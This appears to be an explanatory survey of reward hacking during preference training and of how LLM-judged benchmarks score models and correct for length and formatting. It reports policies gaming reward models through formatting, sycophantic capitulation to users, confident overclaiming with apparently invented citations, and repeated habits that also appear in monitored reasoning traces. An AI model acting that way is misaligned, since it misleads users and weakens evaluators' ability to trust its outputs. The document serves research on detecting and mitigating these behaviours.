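In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favor formatted answers. They removed answers with bold type or lists from a public preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in format, always marking the formatted one as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 new pairs for each format, again with the same text in both answers. An unbiased model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

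| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Formatted version scores higher, lists | Formatted version scores higher, bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The smallest set of planted pairs contained about 100. Ordinary preference data contain the same bias, so this can happen without a company planting such pairs. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, 7.6% of the winning answers used bold type, compared with 4.5% of the losing ones.

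Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against a reward model with both biases, using 60,000 prompts for each method. The starting model used bold type in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. These shares rose to 4% and 45% after ordinary DPO, 23% and 47% after PPO, and 27% and 56% after iterative DPO.

Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds, and the policy writes new answers at the start of each. This helps a rare habit, such as using bold type, to spread. Few answers in the first round contain bold type, so training has little to reinforce. The policy then uses it a little more often, so the next round has more examples to reinforce. Ordinary DPO lacks this feedback because it trains on a single batch of answers from the starting model. The first round of iterative DPO alone, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as ordinary DPO did on all 60,000.

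AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both answers had the same length, rose from 10.2% to 33.1% over the three rounds. Scores on two mathematics tests and a coding test changed by less than four points. Zhang and colleagues do not report this win rate for a policy trained on an unbiased reward model, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from formatting. But the correction for length did not show that the share of answers with bold type had grown about seventyfold.

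Formatting can also move a model several places in a ranking. Zhang and colleagues scored eight models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts with an ordinary reward model and with one they had corrected for bold type and lists. The correction moved Llama 3 70B from second place to fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from third to first, and a system built on GPT-4 Turbo from seventh to third. Both scorers were Llama-based reward models, so these results don't correct AlpacaEval's public ranking, which uses a GPT-4 judge.

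The habits that spread depend on the reward model. Zhang and colleagues tested two open preference models that both favored bold type in more than 95% of pairs. One also favored emojis in 97% of pairs, but the other favored them in only 15%. Training would probably fill answers with emojis under the first model and remove them under the second.

### Agreement and overclaiming

Some habits change the content of an answer but hardly affect its length or layout. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, is the best measured of these. Beigi and colleagues tested whether models stick to a correct answer when the user disagrees. After standard PPO, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 67.6% of the time, up from 34.1% before training. A GPT-4o judge still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 62.3% of comparisons, so someone looking only at the win rate would have concluded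 that the model had simply improved.

Sycophancy arises for the same reason as long answers. People tend to rate answers that support their views more highly, and the reward model learns this preference. Wang and colleagues describe tests of twelve leading models in which larger models were more sycophantic, apparently because they are better at inferring what the user believes. If so, this form of reward hacking becomes easier as models become more capable.

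Overclaiming, or expressing more certainty than the evidence supports, scores better than admitting doubt when the grader cannot check the answer. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a prompt asked for sentences from reliable sources that contained a given phrase. One model supplied two quotations, credited to the Guardian and Forbes, that were almost certainly invented. Another explained that it could not provide word-for-word excerpts. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the quotations.

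### The same answer to every prompt

The runs by Baldo and colleagues produced habits that researchers would not have thought to check for, in addition to the familiar ones of length, formatting and agreement. In these runs, the reward rose for 200 steps while outside scores peaked and fell. The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that had already been given the usual chat training. One reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between counseling replies, and the other on people's preferences between stories.

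At the start of the counseling run, almost no replies began with "Okay". By the end, about 60% did, in a test on 1,000 conversations from outside the training data. In the story-writing run, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in itself. A reader would have no reason to object to "galactic" in one story and would notice the problem only after reading several.

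The counseling benchmark, MindEval, detected part of the change because its judge rates whole conversations with a simulated patient, so repetition across replies can affect the score. The judge scores five criteria from 1 to 6. Between the best checkpoint and the last quarter of the run, the score for natural, unrepetitive communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, which accounts for half of the fall in the overall score. The other four scores each fell by between 0.12 and 0.25. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same conversations, and those scores also peaked early and then declined.

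Some replies were also worse in content. In one conversation, a patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream. The policy responded as if this were how the couple had first met, and asked what she was like on that first date.

The repetition extended to the reasoning that the policy writes before each answer, even though the reward model is given only the answer. In the story-writing run, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum that the prompts came from, grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues point out that each answer depends on the reasoning before it, so patterns that training rewards in the answer can carry over to the reasoning. This is a concern for anyone who reads the traces to monitor a model, and a benchmark that grades only final answers would not detect it.

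A verbal habit has also spread through widely used commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced this to a reward signal for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality, and the signal happened to favor metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. A feedback loop in training then carried the habit into other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

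### Penalties that change during training

Nobody can write a penalty in advance for a habit nobody expects. Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, has a language model look for new habits while training is under way:

1. Every five steps, a large model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. Labels show which answers scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It looks for bad habits among the high-scoring answers and describes each as a penalty that a judge could apply to a single answer. A habit must appear under at least two prompts to count.
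3. A second check discards proposals that overlap with existing penalties. At most one new penalty takes effect at a time.
4. A smaller model then checks every answer against all active penalties, and each one that applies lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty lapses when no answer in a step triggers it.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt score 2.0 and 1.7, and the higher-scoring one opens with "Okay". A penalty of 0.5 for that opening lowers that answer's reward to 1.5, and training then favors the other answer. The penalty works only while some answers avoid the habit, so it is important to find the habit early. If all 16 answers to a prompt open with "Okay", they all lose 0.5, the differences between them stay the same, and the penalty has no effect.

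The method found 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for stories. The penalized counseling habits included asking several questions at once, offering the patient a list of options, and explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked. The story habits included villains who change sides after one short speech and multiple epilogues that restate the theme.

| Training | Counseling, best checkpoint | Counseling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
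|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Policies trained with penalties ended with lower reward model scores but better results on the outside benchmarks. Their final checkpoints were slightly below their peaks but still beat the best checkpoints from ordinary training. Counseling replies triggered fewer than two of the 20 penalties on average, compared with more than four without the method. The "Okay" opening spread at first, as it had in the other run, and stopped only when a penalty targeted it. The counseling result comes from one run of each kind and a benchmark with 50 simulated patients, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

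### When one habit is blocked

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply had a high score and none of the known habits, while the rejected reply had at least one of those habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained a policy against it, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

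The new policy's habits were mostly different, although asking several questions at once was on both lists. One new habit was extreme brevity, and some conversations ended with just "Night." or "Talk soon." Many of the original penalties had been for padding, so the added pairs probably taught the new reward model to prefer shorter replies, and the policy's replies became too short.

Longer conversations did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the earlier replies as context, so it could in principle penalize repeated phrases. The benchmark score still peaked and then fell, and several of the same habits appeared.

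*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this is a general risk of correcting one bias at a time. If a policy can no longer raise its score by writing more, training pushes it toward the next easiest way to do so. The paper names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to grow when a correction targets length. It also cites experiments in which two such corrections weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model less accurate overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the reward model's failure rate more than doubled.

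Answers can also get shorter without getting worse. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and the panel of judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. When they trained a policy only to be harmless, its answers did not get longer, since a brief refusal is often the safest reply, but the answers eventually became strange in other ways. Average length alone is therefore a poor warning sign.

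### What a correction for length can catch

A length correction estimates how much of a judge's preference is due to one answer being longer, and removes that part. It can therefore correct for padding, but not for habits that don't change the length of answers.

| Habit | Effect on length | What it takes to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Large | One answer |
| Lists and bold type | Small | One answer |
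| Agreeing with a mistaken user | Little or none | One answer, and knowledge of the facts |
| Overclaiming | Little or none; can shorten | One answer, and knowledge of the facts |
| Stock opening | A word or two | Many answers |
| One theme for every prompt | Little or none | Many answers |

Overclaiming can even shorten an answer, because "this will work" takes fewer words than listing the conditions under which it might. A separate correction for formatting can adjust for lists and bold type, but not for what the last four rows describe.

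Stock openings and recurring themes are especially hard to detect with a benchmark that grades each prompt separately and averages the results. If a judge gives a galactic story 7 out of 10, a hundred stories of the same standard average 7 whether they are all galactic or all different. The average would not reflect the loss of variety even if the judge graded each story fairly. A simple remedy is to count repeated features across answers. Baldo and colleagues tracked the "Okay" habit by measuring the share of replies that began with that word at successive checkpoints, and the same can be done for the most common openings and the most overused words in any set of answers.

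## How do the four benchmarks score a model?

MT-Bench grades each answer by itself, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and WildBench does both.

### MT-Bench

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model must first write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

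GPT-4 reads the conversation and grades the answer in each turn from 1 to 10. The final score is the average of the 160 grades. Suppose a model gets 9 for the blog post and 5 for a rewrite in which several sentences start with the wrong letter. A perfect rewrite would have earned five more points and raised the final score by 5/160, or about 0.03.

Grading an answer by itself is hard when the judge doesn't know the right answer. On ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues found that the answers it was grading could mislead it even on problems it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put its solution in the grading prompt as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

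About 3,000 votes from 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, provide a check on the GPT-4 judge. When both sides picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the labelers 85% of the time, and the labelers agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the first-turn figures are 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Neighboring checkpoints of a training run are usually similar, so agreement on them is probably closer to 70%.

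Fine-tuning can raise a model's MT-Bench score substantially without adding much knowledge. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score to 47.1 and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged at 6.00. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

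### AlpacaEval 2

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's second version. The tested model and the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, so swapping the tested model and the baseline turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

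One of the instructions is "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose both models answer Canberra, but the tested model adds a sentence about the city and the judge prefers its answer with probability 0.55. Compared with an even 0.5, this raises the win rate by 0.05 × 100/805, or about 0.006 points. A habit that gives the model the same advantage on every instruction raises its win rate by five points.

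A model's score also depends on the judge. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with three judges, and the order of the models stayed the same. But Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% with Mistral Large. Researchers can therefore compare two checkpoints only if the same judge scored both.

### Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, where many requests are too easy to separate good models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe how they reduced 200,000 prompts to 500. They removed duplicates, conversations with several turns and prompts in languages other than English, then grouped the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities:

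- a specific request
- a need for domain knowledge
- complexity
- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- a real-world application

Each quality is worth one point. The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" scores 0, a question about who was US president in 1975 scores 4, and a physics problem about an accelerating airplane scores 6, missing only creativity. Li and colleagues discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. Over 500 topics remained. They chose 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each.

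Arena-Hard's baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and its default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers with it and chooses one of five verdicts: A or B is significantly better, A or B is slightly better, or they tie. It judges every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. Reversing the order helps offset judges' preference for certain positions. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, it preferred whichever came first in 30% of cases.

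In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The judge wrote its own tune and then ruled that GPT-4's was slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, mainly because it had a traditional two-part form. The judge based this on repeat signs that enclose only one section. It also found no significant mistakes in either tune, although both are marked as having four beats to the bar, while GPT-4's bars last two beats and GPT-3.5 Turbo's last three. The verdict may still be right even though the judge's reasons for it are wrong.

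Li and colleagues turn the verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that links rewards to choices in a reward model. Each score is a win rate against the baseline, and the baseline itself scores 50 by definition. Because every comparison includes the baseline, a model's score before any correction for style is its share of wins, with ties counted as half a win and large losses weighted more than small ones.

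The weight given to each verdict strongly affects a model's score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results from five-level GPT-4 verdicts against the same baseline, with the levels evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.67 there but 79.3 on the leaderboard in the paper by Li and colleagues. Even spacing pulls scores toward the middle. A model whose answers are all slightly better than the baseline's gets 0.75, although it has won every comparison.

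### WildBench

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built WildBench from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They kept English conversations of up to five turns and removed toxic ones and near-duplicates. Three language models then rated each task's difficulty, and the team dropped any that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, and human reviewers reduced these to 1,024. About a fifth of the tasks include earlier turns of the conversation.

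Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote and people reviewed. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay on the G20 summit that was full of data, ran longer than 1,200 words and included references to ancient Indian history. The checklist has questions about each of these requirements and about whether the essay has a clear structure. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist as a guide but is also instructed to consider other things, so the grade is not a count of the items an answer satisfies.

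WildBench gives two scores. For WB-Score, the judge grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10. Suppose the G20 essay is graceful and well informed but has only 900 words and no Indian history. The judge might give it a 6, the grade for a fair answer with some issues. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, so this essay gets 2. The leaderboard evidently then multiplies by ten, because GPT-4o's score in 2024 was 65.3, which corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

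For WB-Reward, the judge compares each answer with those of three baselines: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B. An answer earns 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. If an answer is much worse than GPT-4 Turbo's, slightly better than Haiku's and much better than Llama's, its average is (−1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.17. On the leaderboard's scale, GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Haiku and 59.3 against Llama, for an average of 35.7. A score of 0 means the model is on par with its baseline, like a win rate of 50%.

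The checklists helped only a little. Without them, the correlation between WB-Score and human ratings was 0.905, compared with 0.925 with them.

### What the prompts contain

The table gives each benchmark's original setup. The costs are per tested model, at 2024 prices.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of prompts | Baseline | Judge | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Written by researchers | None | GPT-4 | Average grade, 1 to 10 | $10 |
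| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Chosen to resemble requests to the Alpaca demo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, 0 to 100 | $10 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, 0 to 100 | $20 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | 1,024 | WildChat users | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Rescaled grade, −80 to 100 | $5 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward | Same | Same | Three models | GPT-4 Turbo | Average reward, −100 to 100 | $15–20 |

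The benchmarks contain very different mixes of tasks. Lin and colleagues found that more than half of AlpacaEval's instructions are requests for information, while only 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. More than 20 of the instructions are requests for recipes. In Arena-Hard, coding and debugging make up more than 57% of the prompts, partly because of the seven qualities, which Li and colleagues admit may favor technical subjects. WildBench has a more even mix and longer requests, averaging 979 characters compared with 406 for Arena-Hard and 165 for AlpacaEval.

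The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking. One of the models in the WildBench paper is a version of Llama 3 8B trained on preferences with SimPO, a method related to DPO. On AlpacaEval, it beat the far larger Llama 3 70B, but it lost to it on the other two benchmarks:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | WB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 41.1 | 60.4 |

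Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt. On WildBench, the small model was about as good as the large one at creative writing and finding information, but weaker overall. Similarly, if a policy gets better at giving advice and worse at writing code during training, its AlpacaEval score may rise while its Arena-Hard score falls, even if both judges are perfectly accurate. A disagreement between benchmarks is therefore not in itself a sign of reward hacking.

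### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The standard evidence for these benchmarks is that they rank models much as voters on Chatbot Arena do. Researchers report this as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight line. The papers from 2024 report the following figures:

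| Comparison | Models | Correlation | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | WB-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Spearman | – | 0.98 | – | – |
| Li and colleagues, votes on English prompts | 20 | Spearman | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 | – |
| Li and colleagues, votes on hard prompts, corrected for style | 20 | Spearman | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | – |
| Lin and colleagues, hard prompts | 14 | Spearman | 0.97 | 0.92 | – | 0.98 |
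| Lin and colleagues, hard prompts | 14 | Pearson | 0.93 | 0.95 | – | 0.97 |
| Lin and colleagues, hard prompts | 6 | Pearson | 0.91 | 0.89 | – | 0.98 |

AlpacaEval's agreement with human voters ranges from 0.88 to 0.98, and each team found that its own benchmark agreed best. Arena-Hard's best-known figure, 98.6%, is not in the table because it comes from correcting both the benchmark and the human votes for style.

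The choice of models explains part of the spread. A benchmark that ranks six strong models correctly, except that it swaps first with second and third with fourth, has a Spearman correlation of 0.89. Adding eight much weaker models, all ranked correctly at the bottom, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the benchmark is no better at ranking strong models. Lin and colleagues report separate figures for the top six models because new models will compete with those. AlpacaEval's Pearson correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.89 when they leave out the other eight.

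However, a correlation based on six models is imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval for Arena-Hard's 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99, and the one for WB-Reward's 0.98 runs from about 0.8 to nearly 1. The difference between the two correlations is therefore not enough to show which benchmark is better.

Which benchmark agrees better with Chatbot Arena also depends on the correlation used. Across the same 14 models, Arena-Hard has a higher Spearman correlation than AlpacaEval but a lower Pearson correlation. Dubois and colleagues prefer Spearman because win rates level off near 0 and 100 while Chatbot Arena's ratings do not, so the relationship between the two would not be linear even if they ranked the models identically.

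Agreement also depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the Spearman correlation was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Combining the first two judges gave 0.97. On WildBench, Lin and colleagues got very similar results from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large. This may be because the checklists give every judge the same criteria, but neither team tested this.

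The main weakness of this evidence for studying a training run is that it comes from comparing finished models, mostly from different developers and of very different ability. Checkpoints from one run differ much less in ability, and much of the difference may lie in habits that training has reinforced. A benchmark could reliably rank GPT-4 above Llama 2 and still put two such checkpoints in the wrong order. The human standard, Chatbot Arena, is also imperfect. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because its voters may attend more to surface features than to accuracy.

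### The benchmarks in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is still active, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new models throughout the first half of October. But the published correlations compare the benchmarks with Arena's rankings from 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were among the leading models.

Arena-Hard has had the most substantial update. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, version 2 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The baseline for the hard prompts appears to be OpenAI's o3-mini. NVIDIA's evaluation code, NeMo Skills, uses o3-mini in its version 2 settings, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists that model at exactly 50. Li and colleagues advertised frequent updates, but LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page shows that the dataset last changed in May 2025.

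The other three have changed less. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval have fixed sets of prompts. WildBench came out in two versions in the spring of 2024, and the newest leaderboard in its paper dates from that September. That leaderboard ranks models by a new measure, WB-Elo, which starts from each model's Chatbot Arena rating and adjusts it using WildBench results. WB-Elo therefore agrees with Chatbot Arena partly because it starts from the same ratings, and WB-Score or WB-Reward is a better choice for researchers who want an independent measure.

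Strong models score near the maximum on some of the older benchmarks. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Wizwand lists DeepSeek's R1 at 92.3 on the original Arena-Hard but only 57.4 on version 2, which uses stronger opponents.

Strong models are now approaching the top of version 2 as well. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 89.1 on the hard prompts for an open model with 106 billion parameters that a team at Amazon trained, and 90.3 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The strongest commercial models are more capable than either and presumably have even less room to improve their scores. At that level, a small change in the win rate reflects a large change in quality. On the Bradley-Terry scale, going from 90% to 95% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 68%.

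Models have more room to improve on creative writing. Rufus-Air scored 53.0 on that part, and the highest score Chang and colleagues list is 61.5, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The two parts can also rank models differently. GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer trained from the same base model as Rufus-Air, scored only 55.0 on the hard prompts but beat Rufus-Air at creative writing with 60.3. Averaging the two parts would hide this difference.

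The judge models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 also date from 2025, so in 2026 they often grade models more capable than themselves. Arena-Hard's original instructions tell the judge to compare both answers with its own, which helps only if the judge's answer is right. On a hard programming task, a judge that makes a mistake in its own solution may mark down a better answer for not making the same mistake.

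## How do the benchmarks correct for length and formatting?

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a regression on the judge's verdicts to remove the effect of length, and Arena-Hard's regression also corrects for formatting. WildBench uses a simpler rule that cancels some wins by longer answers. MT-Bench has no correction. The other three benchmarks apply their corrections after the judging, so they change the scores but not the answers or the verdicts.

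### AlpacaEval's regression

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the tested model wins on instruction x as

P(win) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(g) + ψ · γₓ),

where logistic is the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model. The three terms represent the model, the length gap and the instruction:

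- θ is the model's general strength against the baseline.
- g is the length of the tested answer minus that of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of this difference across instructions. The function tanh levels off at 1, because extra length brings diminishing returns. It turns a gap of 0.5 into 0.46, a gap of 1.5 into 0.91 and a gap of 3 into 0.995. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge.
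- γₓ reflects how well models in general do against the baseline on that instruction, and ψ measures how closely the tested model follows this pattern.

Suppose γₓ is −1 for a coding task at which the baseline excels and 0.5 for a recipe request. With θ = 0.2, ψ = 1 and answers of equal length, the model would win 31% of the time on the coding task and 67% on the recipe request. Without the instruction term, a model that happened to write its longest answers on easy instructions would seem to win because of length.

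Dubois and colleagues first estimate the 805 values of γ with a joint regression on all the leaderboard's models, holding ψ at 1. They then keep γ fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, choosing the values that make the judge's preferences most probable. Because the models are fitted separately, a new entry does not change older scores. But two checkpoints of one policy also get different values of φ, so part of the difference between their controlled scores may come from error in estimating the length effect.

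The last step is to set g to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, this removes the length term, and the controlled win rate is 100 times the average of logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ) over all instructions. It keeps the symmetry of the raw win rate, and the baseline still scores 50 against itself.

### A decline hidden by longer answers

The two win rates can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose that φ is 0.8 for two checkpoints of the same policy, and that the later checkpoint is weaker but writes longer answers. We ignore the instruction term for simplicity.

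| Checkpoint | Model term | Length gap | Length term | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37 | 63.9% | 55.0% |
| Late | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.72 | 67.4% | 50.0% |

The raw win rate rises by 3.5 points because the length term grows more than the model term shrinks. The controlled win rate uses only the model term, so it falls by 5 points.

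The gap between the two rates also grows, from 8.9 to 17.4 points. *AdaDPO* (2026) proposes a variant of DPO and uses this gap to measure length exploitation. Across 16 combinations of training settings, the variant had a higher controlled win rate than ordinary DPO in 13, but a higher raw win rate in only 9. In 14, its controlled rate was higher relative to its raw rate than ordinary DPO's was. The gap shows how much length contributed to the raw rate, but not whether the extra text was useless.

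### Verbose, concise and truncated answers

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible:

| Model | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
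| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

The range shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, and Mixtral's controlled rate hardly changed. The correction had less effect on the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose range shrank from 13.8 points to 12.2. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out things the user needs.

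Across the models tested, the standard deviation of the three win rates fell from 25% to 10% of their mean. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with five models in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and found a similar drop, from 27.9% to 11.0%.

The correction also raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 0.944 to 0.953, when they used Chatbot Arena's ranking from August 2024, which covered more models. When they used a version of that ranking corrected for length, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969. Human voters also favor longer answers, so agreement with their uncorrected votes is a poor test of whether a benchmark has removed the effect of length.

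In a harder test, Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple regression gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The model now won when its answers were as long as the baseline's and lost when they were short, so the losses looked like an effect of length in the regression.

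The remedy was to penalize large values of φ (regularization), which makes the model term account for as much of the poor performance as it can. The penalty reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A policy could produce the same pattern without anyone trying to cheat, for example by giving very short answers to tasks it cannot do.

### When every answer is longer than the baseline's

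The regression works best when some of the tested model's answers are longer than the baseline's and others are shorter, because the data then show how the judge treats answers of about equal length. Late in a training run, nearly all the answers may be longer, and the controlled win rate is then an extrapolation beyond the data.

Tanh makes this worse because it levels off at large gaps. Suppose a late checkpoint has gaps spread evenly between 1.5 and 5, a true model term of 0 and a φ of 0.8. The length term is then between 0.72 and 0.80 for every answer, so the expected win rate ranges only from 67.4% to 69.0%. A regression with a model term of 0.79 and no length effect predicts about 69% throughout, which would be hard to tell apart from the predictions of the true values with 805 noisy verdicts. Yet the controlled win rate would be 69% under that regression instead of the correct 50%.

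Regularization favors the alternative because it penalizes large values of φ. The penalty that protects against truncation can therefore leave most of the length bias in place for a policy that always writes long answers. The remaining bias depends on the strength of the penalty, which Dubois and colleagues describe as weak. Researchers can check for the problem by counting how many of a checkpoint's answers are shorter than the baseline's.

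A simpler method, the length-balanced win rate, has the same weakness. It computes one win rate for instructions where the tested model's answer is longer and another for those where it is shorter, then averages the two. If only 20 of 805 answers are shorter, those 20 determine half the score. It was also far easier to manipulate by truncating answers, which raised it by 40.8 points.

### When length carries useful content

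A longer answer may be better because it tells the reader more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides the quality a judge perceives into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The paper measures it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

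Hu and colleagues made GPT-4 Turbo's answers longer without adding information by pasting each one three times in a row. The judge preferred the result to the original less than half the time. Detailed answers, however, beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Judges therefore do not reward length alone, and a correction based on length can remove credit for useful information as well as for padding.

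Hu and colleagues also had people compare GPT-4 Turbo's answers under different instructions with its ordinary answers. In a second comparison, people saw baseline answers of similar length:

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Human win rate, ordinary baseline | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Human win rate, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
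| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
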